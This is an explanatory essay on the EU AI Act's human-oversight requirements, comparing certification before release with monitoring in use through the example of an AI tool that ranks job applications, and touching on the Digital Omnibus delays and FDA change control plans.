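# Human oversight of AI systems as a requirement: certification before release, monitoring in use, and intended use

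## What human oversight is and when it can be applied

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor it and can correct, override or stop it to reduce harm. Lawmakers require it mainly where a system's errors could do serious damage, such as in medicine, policing, credit or employment. In the European Union, the requirement is in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (Enqvist, 2023) described the draft Act's requirement as the first general one of its kind in European law, and divided the subject into three questions: what people oversee, when they do it, and who they are. The question of when causes much confusion because very different activities are all called human oversight.

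For example, a software company develops a tool that ranks job applications and sells it to employers. One employer receives, say, 2,000 applications for a post. The tool compares each application with the job description, scores it and sorts the list by score. Two recruiters read the top 60 and invite ten people to interview. The employer rejects the other 1,990 applicants by email.

Human oversight of the hiring tool can take several forms, each good at catching a different sort of error. The company's engineers could try the tool on old applications before they sell it. The employer could decline to buy it, or buy it and forbid its use for certain posts. A recruiter could read some applications from the bottom of the list before the rejections go out, or reopen one after an applicant complains. Someone in the personnel department could compare how men and women fared at the end of the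 year, and a manager could switch the tool off.

The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of an online guide to the EU's AI Act, lists automated matching and ranking tools for recruitment as high-risk, the class with the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The Commission classes them this way because AI in recruitment may carry on historical patterns of discrimination. In another of the Commission's examples, an employment agency uses a system to rank candidates for vacancies, and caseworkers "may rely heavily on the system" to get through large volumes of applications. The duties for hiring tools do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date.

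### The people and the purpose

The software company is the provider, which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

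This division of labour goes back to the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020, in which the European Commission set out its plans for the law. The Commission thought each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. Developers can do most about risks that arise during development, but they may have little control once a customer is using the product.

The provider does control the description of the product. The intended purpose of a system is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. Suppose the manual says the ranking tool is for sorting applications to office jobs, where a recruiter reads a sample from the whole list and makes the selection. An employer that uses the scores to decide which existing staff to dismiss is using the tool outside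 its intended purpose. The two recruiters who never read past number 60 are too, though less obviously. Busy people can be expected to skip the bottom of a long list, so the Act's term for this behaviour would be reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers use outside the intended purpose that could result from ordinary human conduct.

An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor the system or review its outputs, and who has the authority to intervene. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that, at minimum, a person must be able to intervene or overrule the algorithm's decision, which can include adjusting its risk settings. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, adds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the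 person needs proper training. By this standard, a recruiter who may look at the ranking but must invite the top ten is not an overseer. In practice, a recruiter who has the authority to change the ranking but only four seconds to spend on each application is not an overseer either.

According to In Principle's legal analysis, *Human oversight of AI systems*, the Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but no sentence in it directly requires deployers to carry out that oversight. The analysis concludes that deployers still have this duty because they must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures.

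The applicant is the affected person. She did not buy or choose the tool and has no control over its settings. *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that candidates are entitled to know that an employer is using AI and, under Article 86 of the Act, to ask for the main factors behind a decision. These rights do not make her an overseer, though her question may prompt a recruiter to look at her file again.

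### Two timelines

In human oversight, "before" and "after" can refer to either of two events. One is the system's release, when the provider puts it on the market or into service. The other is the moment when a single decision takes effect for a particular person. A recruiter who checks a tool's rejection before the email goes out acts before the decision takes effect but after the tool's release, which may have been years earlier.

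The EDPS distinguishes oversight before deployment, oversight in real time and audits of past decisions. It considers real-time oversight the most consequential because a person can still prevent the harm. But the person has to notice the error, and some errors do not show in a single case. If a hiring tool misreads a foreign diploma and ranks a well-qualified accountant 1,400th, a recruiter who opens the file will probably notice. If the tool takes a few points off every application with a career break, a recruiter cannot see the fault in any single file, because each affected applicant just looks slightly weaker. Someone has to compare results across many applications to find it, either in tests before release or in the records afterwards.

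The moment when a decision takes effect is also harder to identify than it seems. The employer formally rejects the applicant ranked 1,400th when it sends the email, but she lost her chance earlier, when the recruiters stopped reading at 60. The EDPS notes more generally that a recommendation reaches its user after a chain of automated steps, in which the system has already determined which data matter and what to infer from them. If the employer places its human check just before the email, most of the decision has already been made.

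Release does not clearly separate development from use either, because providers update software and some systems keep learning in use. In 2020 the European Commission warned that such systems may need repeated assessment over their lifetime. A major update to the ranking tool restarts the system's timeline, even though recruiters may see no change on their screens.

### The forms of oversight in the 2020 White Paper

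The White Paper lists a few forms that oversight could take. The European Commission did not mean the list to be complete, but it covers both timelines. The last column applies each form to the ranking tool.

| Form of oversight | The Commission's example | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an output takes effect | Only a person may reject an application for social security benefits | No rejection goes out until a recruiter has read the application and agreed |
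| Review afterwards | An AI system may turn down a credit card application, but human review must be possible | Rejections go out at once, and an applicant can ask a recruiter to look again |
| Live monitoring, with power to stop | A driverless car has a stop button or procedure for when a person finds it unsafe | A manager watches the scores come in and suspends the tool if they look wrong |
| Limits built in at design | A driverless car stops operating in poor visibility, when its sensors may be less reliable | The tool gives no score to an application it cannot read, and passes it to a recruiter |

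Approval beforehand is the most demanding form of oversight. Applied to all 2,000 applications, it uses up much of the time the employer bought the tool to save. Review afterwards takes far less work, but it depends on applicants suspecting a mistake and writing in, and by then somebody else may have the job. Live monitoring suits sudden failures. A manager would notice if the tool suddenly began rejecting everyone from one university, but probably not if it took a few points off for a career break.

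Limits built in at design differ from the other measures on the list because no person needs to be present when they operate. The provider's staff exercise human judgment earlier, when they decide what the tool must not attempt. This only works if the tool can detect that it has reached its limit. The EDPS warns that automated systems are often poor at assessing the limits of their own abilities, and that even one that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have given it an explicit way to hand the case over. The tool can easily detect a scanned application that comes out as gibberish, but it can't distinguish the misread diploma from any other.

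The European Commission said that the type and degree of oversight should depend in particular on the system's intended use and its effects on people and companies. Nearly the same software could sort job applications or enquiries from suppliers, but only the first use would call for close supervision. The Commission proposed to treat using AI in recruitment as high-risk in every sector of the economy. The EDPS (2026) likewise says that oversight should fit the context and be proportionate to the risk.

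The Commission wrote that human oversight helps ensure that an AI system "does not undermine human autonomy or cause other adverse effects". It did not specify whose autonomy it meant. In hiring, this could mean the recruiter's freedom to judge or the applicant's say over her own life. Article 14 of the AI Act has a different emphasis, stating that human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

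### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A second set of terms is a year older and still more common. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel set up by the Commission, distinguished three modes of oversight in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without a person's active participation. In Principle concludes that the result, such as a refusal of service, is then a conscious human decision. With a human on the loop, the process can run automatically while a person monitors it. A human in command decides whether and how to use the system, and need not follow individual cases. In Principle gives the example of a system that sets pay rises, where nobody examines each rise but somebody checks that the results as a whole keep to a set level of parity.

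In the hiring example, one employer can have all three kinds of oversight. The recruiter who must confirm each rejection is in the loop, and the manager who watches the scores is on the loop. The head of personnel is in command, allowing the tool for trainee posts, ruling it out for senior ones and reviewing the shortlists every quarter.

Writers do not use the terms consistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, define human-in-command as ultimate authority over a system. Their example, however, is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's recommendations about safety risks in a clinical trial, and In Principle would call that person in the loop. Their example of human-in-the-loop is a system that screens possible participants for a trial, with a researcher who reviews its selections. A researcher who reviews only the people the system selected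 will never see the suitable ones it left out, and recruiters who read only the top 60 have the same problem. *Judges-in-the-loop?* uses the term more strictly, for a person who reviews each output and decides whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. An applicant who is told that a person is "in the loop" therefore learns very little until she knows which outputs that person reviews.

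A recruiter may see every application without judging each one herself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, define automation bias as the human tendency to over-rely on the outputs of AI. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 31 out of 100 beside a name may read the application expecting a weak candidate. If she then confirms the rejection mainly because the tool proposed it, the decision is in effect automated. The EDPS uses researcher Ben Wagner's term for this, "quasi-automation", and concludes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

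### Four positions

Most participants in the debate agree that a tool like this one needs some human control, but disagree about when it should apply and who should exercise it. Advocates of certification want somebody to check before release that the tool meets set requirements, including that its users can understand, override and stop it. Advocates of monitoring in use emphasize what providers and employers learn after release, when real recruiters use the tool to assess real applicants. Others hold that a person must make the decision in each serious case, so that nobody loses a job because of a score that no one examined. The last position, which Kandikatla and Radeljić quote from the scholar Ben Green's 2022 work on government algorithms, is that individual overseers cannot do what oversight policies require of them, and that institutions should take over the central role.

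## The case for certifying human oversight before release

Advocates of certification argue that some harms cannot be repaired afterwards. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of an insulin pump in its guide to human oversight. A faulty device misreads the patient's blood sugar, the AI system proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it and the patient injects it. Monitoring might reveal the fault within a day, but that is too late for this patient. A bad ranking of job applicants does less damage, but it is also hard to reverse once other people have the jobs.

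The organisation that uses a system is often badly placed to check it. The employer sees scores and a manual, and has little idea how the tool produced the scores. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and suggests what an outsider would need to check a system. When a company becomes the new provider of somebody else's system, for example by substantially modifying it, the original provider must normally hand over the technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. An employer that only uses the tool has no right to test it under this provision.

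The provider's design also determines whether anyone can intervene in time. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, describes how a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for the driver to stop paying attention, and alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision to take back control. Even a well-trained driver cannot take over a car in that time.

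The equivalent choices in a hiring tool are easier to overlook. If the screen shows only the top 60 names, or the software sends rejections as soon as it sorts the list, even a conscientious recruiter with full authority can't help the accountant ranked 1,400th. The employer can hire more recruiters but usually can't redesign the screen.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act turns this reasoning into duties for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed the date the article applies but did not change its wording, as the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 shows.

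Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers must therefore do this work before release, even though the oversight happens later. The article does not define "effectively", and much of the argument about testing is about what that word means.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in foreseeable ways. The provider of the hiring tool therefore has to consider recruiters who stop reading at number 60. Oversight matters particularly for residual risks, which persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. For example, the provider may have removed the career-break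 fault from its data but not know about the misread foreign diplomas, which recruiters would then need to catch.

Human oversight is not meant to make a bad tool acceptable. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann compares the Act's approach to a rule from safety engineering that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the remaining risk is unacceptable even after state-of-the-art measures, nobody should deploy the system. The rule is easier to apply to injuries than to discrimination. The Act sets no figure for how much bias is acceptable, and Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time.

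Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure for the hiring tool might block all rejections until a recruiter has opened a random sample of low-ranked applications. Alternatively, the manual could tell the employer to read such a sample. The provider would only have to write a paragraph, but the instruction works only if busy recruiters follow it.

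Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for overseers. The last column gives measures that AESIA suggests for each.

| What the overseer must be able to do | In hiring | AESIA's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter knows that the tool struggles with scanned applications, and notices if scores jump after an update | Clear information about capabilities and limitations |
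| Remain aware of automation bias | She realises that a score of 31 may colour her reading of an application | Training, and a test mode that produces deliberate errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 31 measures the match with the job description, not the chance that the applicant would do the job well | Language suited to the user, and explanations of what would have changed the result |
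| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She invites the applicant ranked 1,400th | A level of human control chosen to suit the use |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A manager suspends the tool halfway through, and recruiters take over the remaining files | An immediate off switch, where needed with a plan for continuing the work |

The provider has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves it some discretion. It can install an off switch and know that it works, but it has much less control over whether a recruiter remains aware of her own bias.

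AESIA goes further than Article 14 on when people should step in. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. A recruiter following this advice would have to confirm all 1,990 rejections. AESIA is wary of letting the system act first and reversing mistakes later, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo. Its guide is not binding, however, and Article 14 does not require this validation for hiring tools.

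Article 14(5) does require something similar for remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to find out who somebody is. If a system at a stadium matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, the operator may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only place where Article 14 specifies a number of overseers.

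The rule has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it does not apply if two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt its police from a safeguard that the stadium must follow, even though a false match by the police may lead to an arrest.

### Who checks the provider's work

The Act's term for the check before release is a conformity assessment. In some cases a notified body, an outside organisation approved by national authorities for the purpose, must take part. Most of the listed high-risk uses need no outside check, according to *Article 43*, RGPD's web copy of the provision on these assessments. Providers of high-risk systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts assess their own systems, unless the system is biometric or part of a regulated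 product.

Biometric systems face stricter rules. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the official European standards or, where available, substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

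A third route applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus rewrote this part of Article 43. The manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. If that law lets manufacturers assess their own products, they may do so only when they have applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI requirements, including oversight.

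Self-assessment is mainly an examination of documents and procedures. According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, the internal procedures it uses to meet the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and checks that the design process and the plans for monitoring after release are consistent with that documentation. None of these steps expressly requires the provider to watch a recruiter use the tool. A notified body also examines the quality management system and the documentation, but it has less reason to be lenient.

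Article 43 allows the European Commission to extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other self-assessed uses. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission could therefore strengthen certification without a new law.

A certified system also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will continue using it. If the system continues to learn in use, however, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider of the hiring tool can therefore avoid repeated assessments by documenting at the first one how the tool will adjust its scoring as it learns, though this makes the quality of that assessment more important.

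### What technical standards add

The provider of the hiring tool has to decide what effective oversight means before checking for it. Harmonised standards are meant to help. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as technical specifications that spell out the law's requirements in detail. If a provider follows one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume the system meets the corresponding requirement.

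Most of these standards do not exist yet. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed this deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, gives 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the end of public comments (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a document mainly for providers, with requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so the same text will have to cover both insulin pumps and hiring tools.

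To save time, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets them skip the formal vote on a draft that does well in its public enquiry and deal with any comments in the next edition. If they do this for a standard on human oversight, the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

The delay affects providers differently. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, a biometric provider must have its system assessed by a notified body. The provider of a hiring tool still assesses itself, but has no official definition of what is good enough. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that this leaves companies unsure whether they comply, while allowing almost any arrangement to pass. A company may later give an auditor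 a plausible justification for whatever it did.

### How to test whether oversight works

The easiest test is a checklist. Langer and colleagues give sample items: the overseer has learned about the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training and has a stop button. An auditor could go through such a list quickly and would notice if a provider had left out the button, but would learn little about whether a recruiter would ever press it. It is also unclear where the list should end, since it could include the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

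AESIA's suggestion is closer to the actual work. The provider adds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test and train staff. In the hiring tool, this mode might rank a well-qualified accountant near the bottom to test whether a recruiter corrects the ranking. AESIA would allow it only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake. The provider would have to build the mode, and the employer would need realistic applications and some hours of its recruiters' time.

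This would show whether particular people catch particular errors, though a small test can't measure their ability precisely. If a recruiter catches 14 of 20 planted errors (70%), a 95% confidence interval for her underlying success rate runs from about 48% to 85%. She may also look harder because she knows it is a test. And the provider can only plant errors it has thought of, which probably excludes the misread diplomas.

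Experiments with more participants could answer broader questions. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and choose the right outputs to override. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining a score, which would help a provider improve the tool as well as certify it.

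The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes making randomised controlled trials a compulsory part of conformity assessment. For the hiring tool, researchers could randomly assign recruiters to work with or without its scores, give everyone the same applications, and count the suitable candidates that each group missed. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group did better because it had better recruiters. The article adds that nobody should use a system in its current form if it has biases that human oversight cannot prevent, a consequence that the AI Act does not spell out.

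Studies of how well people oversee the system are the most convincing evidence a provider could offer, and the most expensive. Langer and colleagues point out that they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that one study is often not enough. It is also unclear whether a provider should repeat them after every software update or change of staff. The results may not apply to other uses either. Recruiters who correct a hiring tool well when hiring accountants may do worse when hiring nurses, and before release the provider may not know who its customers will be.

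An experiment also needs a correct answer to compare with the overseer's decision. A doctor can often say which insulin dose was wrong, but experts may disagree about which of two applicants an employer should have invited. No system can satisfy all definitions of fairness at once, so researchers would have to choose one before they could count a decision as unfair. Overseers of hiring tools may also need training in ethical reasoning, which is harder to test than knowing how to use a stop button.

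Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running experiments where a checklist gives no clear result. That seems reasonable for hiring tools. A provider could use a checklist for every update and save experiments for major changes to the ranking or the screen. But a provider seems to have little reason to pay for experiments when it may assess itself on paper and no standard requires them.

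### The postponed start

Article 14 of the AI Act was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

In the amending law's preamble, the European Parliament and the Council of member states blame the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Those two delays are connected. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents independent assessment companies, said many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities. Until they designated authorities, no assessment company could become a notified body.

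The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Companies can now plan around those dates, but the standard on oversight may not be finished by then.

Older products get a further concession. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without extra certification until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain on the market without a conformity assessment, while a competitor's identical tool that goes on sale a month later would need one. This exception is awkward for the argument that checks should come before release, because it gives providers a reason to keep an old design,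 including an old screen that makes oversight difficult.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, for regulated products where the law specific to the product protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

### The dispute over the burden on providers

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that postponing providers' duties does not make those duties any better. Standards that apply across healthcare, policing and education may suit one field and be almost meaningless in another. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it at the end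 of 2027. Raposo also disputes that complicated rules necessarily protect people's rights, since they favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with them.

Teichmann defends the Act's basic design as proportionate. Most AI systems, such as spam filters and video games, face no mandatory requirements, and the heavy duties apply to uses that could seriously harm people. Even there, providers have to reduce risk only as far as is reasonably practicable, not to zero, and Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the danger. On this view, a company that wants to sort thousands of job applicants can fairly bear the cost of showing that somebody can correct its tool.

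Teichmann and Raposo partly address different questions. Teichmann shows that the duties are proportionate in principle, while much of Raposo's evidence concerns whether companies can carry them out. Even a sensible duty can become a heavy burden when nobody can tell a small company what would satisfy it. Missing standards affect both medical devices and ordinary hiring tools. The shortage of notified bodies is a strong objection for medical devices, but it has little bearing on an ordinary hiring tool, whose provider doesn't need a notified body.

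Paperwork is a burden for the provider of a hiring tool. AESIA's guide lists 32 documents that could help to demonstrate compliance with Article 14 alone. It assigns 20 to the provider, 11 to the deployer, and one, on biometric identification, to both. The Digital Omnibus lets smaller companies submit technical documentation on a simplified form, and it lets providers adapt their quality management to their size as long as the level of protection stays the same. Raposo gives no estimate of compliance costs, so it is difficult to judge how much these measures help.

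Delay also harms other people. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, objects in *The AI Omnibus* that companies and authorities already use AI in workplaces, public services and policing, and that postponement leaves the people affected without the promised safeguards for longer. Until December 2027, Article 14 gives a rejected job applicant no assurance that a recruiter was able to override the tool.

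## The case for monitoring systems in use

A conformity assessment describes a system as it was when it was assessed. The provider of the hiring tool may do the assessment well, testing the ranking on old applications, watching recruiters use the screen and fixing what goes wrong. Advocates of monitoring in use point out that the tool, the applicants and the recruiters may all be different a year later.

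If applicants start using chatbots that copy phrases from the job advertisement, a tool that compares applications with the job description may score most of them highly. The ranking is then much less informative than it was in the test, even though the software has not changed. Recruiters' habits can change too. They may read 200 applications in the first month because they do not yet trust the tool, but only 60 by the summer. In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS notes that people can become less vigilant when a system rarely fails in an obvious way, so a good record can weaken the oversight that the provider tested.

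Providers also update their systems, often for good reasons. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says that one of the greatest potential benefits of AI is its ability to improve through repeated changes, including by learning from real-world data. If the law barred changes after certification, users would be stuck with each system's faults.

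No test before release can cover every setting either. The EDPS gives the example of car manufacturers, who assume that people will drive in habitable climates because preparing every car for the extreme Arctic would cost too much. Such assumptions are riskier for automated decisions in places the designer cannot predict. The provider of the hiring tool might test it on office jobs in three countries and then sell it to a hospital in a fourth. Sometimes the evidence does not exist before release. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings wants to retrain it for patients with a particular condition because it previously had too little data on them.

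Article 82 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that comply with every requirement and still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The article appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law.

### Live supervision and aggregate results

Monitoring can mean live supervision, in which an overseer follows outputs as they appear, or looking for patterns across many past outcomes. Live supervision suits sudden failures, because a manager can stop them before any rejection goes out.

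The EDPS holds that live oversight can be the most consequential stage because it offers this opportunity to step in early. Its paper also gives many reasons why an overseer may miss the opportunity, such as too little time, unclear instructions or a screen that makes it hard to intervene. The EDPS warns organisations not to skimp on testing in the belief that staff will catch whatever goes wrong. It therefore supports live oversight alongside checks before release, not in place of them.

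Aggregate results can reveal the career-break penalty, but only with enough data. If 300 of the 2,000 applicants have had a career break and are as well qualified as the rest, about nine of the top 60 should come from this group. If only five do, it could easily be chance, since a shortfall that large would appear in roughly one ranking in ten even without a penalty. If the employer fills ten such posts and finds 50 of these applicants across the ten top-60 lists instead of the expected 90, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but by then the employer will have sent out ten rounds of rejections.

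Aggregate results may also never reveal a fault that affects only a handful of people a year. The employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so it cannot simply count the tool's mistakes. It can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to them. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extended this permission to deployers where strictly necessary, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

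Some organisations have a person review a sample of individual decisions, which falls between the two methods. Its success depends heavily on the sample size. If the tool has misread the diplomas of 20 of the 1,940 applicants below the top 60, a recruiter who reads 50 of the 1,940 files at random has about a 41% chance of opening at least one of the 20 misread files. If she reads 200, the chance rises to about 89%. The EDPS points out that sampled decisions have usually taken effect before anyone reviews them, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

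An employer can monitor its overseers too. The EDPS describes how airport-style X-ray screening software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the operator whether she caught them. In hiring, the employer could mix a few invented applications with wrong scores into the real ones. Spain's AI agency would keep planted errors out of live use, but they are less risky when the application doesn't belong to a real person.

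### What the AI Act requires after release

Article 26 of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's text, sets out the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions, so if those are vague, the monitoring is likely to be vague too. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose.

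The employer must also keep the tool's automatic logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may not be able to compare a full year's results for men and women.

If the employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the tool. Article 26 sets no numerical threshold for this. A personnel department that finds 50 people where it expected 90 has to decide whether that is reason enough, perhaps in the middle of a hiring round, when staff are reluctant to read 2,000 applications by hand.

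Article 72 makes the provider responsible for post-market monitoring. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of these, in Article 14, is that people can oversee the system effectively. The provider of the hiring tool should therefore check whether recruiters still open low-ranked files, as well as whether the scores are accurate. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could include the applicants' chatbots.

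Providers depend on their customers for much of this information. Employers hold the applications and the final decisions, but they may not want to share evidence that they have discriminated. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data. This exemption may be necessary for investigations, but the provider of a policing system could then know little about errors that lead to wrongful arrests.

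The Digital Omnibus kept these duties but changed the rules for the monitoring plan, which the provider must include in its technical documentation. Article 72 originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template, listing what every plan must contain, by 2 February 2026. Under the amended version in the Official Journal, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties for hiring tools start. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. The change will also make plans harder to compare, and a provider that prefers not to examine its results by sex will have no binding list requiring it to do so.

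When monitoring reveals a serious incident, the provider must report it under Article 73. In Osborne Clarke's text, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the category that matters most in hiring. If most applicants with career breaks are women, for example, the tool's penalty for those breaks could amount to unlawful sex discrimination.

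The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. These limits start when someone becomes aware of the incident, so a company that avoids looking for discrimination has less to report. This makes the duty to monitor actively more important.

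The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on incident reports. The Commission published a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

Authorities can also act on their own initiative. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Osborne Clarke's text defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. An order only to withdraw the hiring tool would therefore leave it running at employers that already had it. If the company does not act, the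 authority must impose its own restrictions.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, including a rejected applicant, can also complain to the authority. If the documents do not settle the matter, a public body that enforces equality law can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the tool. This power is useful because an individual applicant sees only her own rejection.

It is unclear when providers' duties under Articles 72 and 73 begin. The Digital Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but these articles are in Chapter IX. A policy tracker entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists them as applying to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. However, the main rules defining high-risk systems were postponed, so a company could argue that it has no high-risk system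 to monitor yet.

The exception for older products leaves a larger gap because, as worded in the Official Journal, it exempts companies from the Act's rules on these products generally, not just from certification. Until the design of such a tool changes significantly, neither its provider nor a private employer appears to have any duty under the Act to monitor it. Yet changes in applicants' behaviour are likely to make an old design less reliable. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

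### How the FDA approves updates in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plan combines certification with monitoring. A manufacturer can include such a plan when it applies to sell a medical device that uses AI. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and if it approves both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The plans are optional, according to FDA slides.

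A predetermined change control plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and their expected benefits and risks. The August 2025 version of FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, keeps these three parts.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples from 2024 is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the AI model with more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, may not fall below the original's by more than a set margin.

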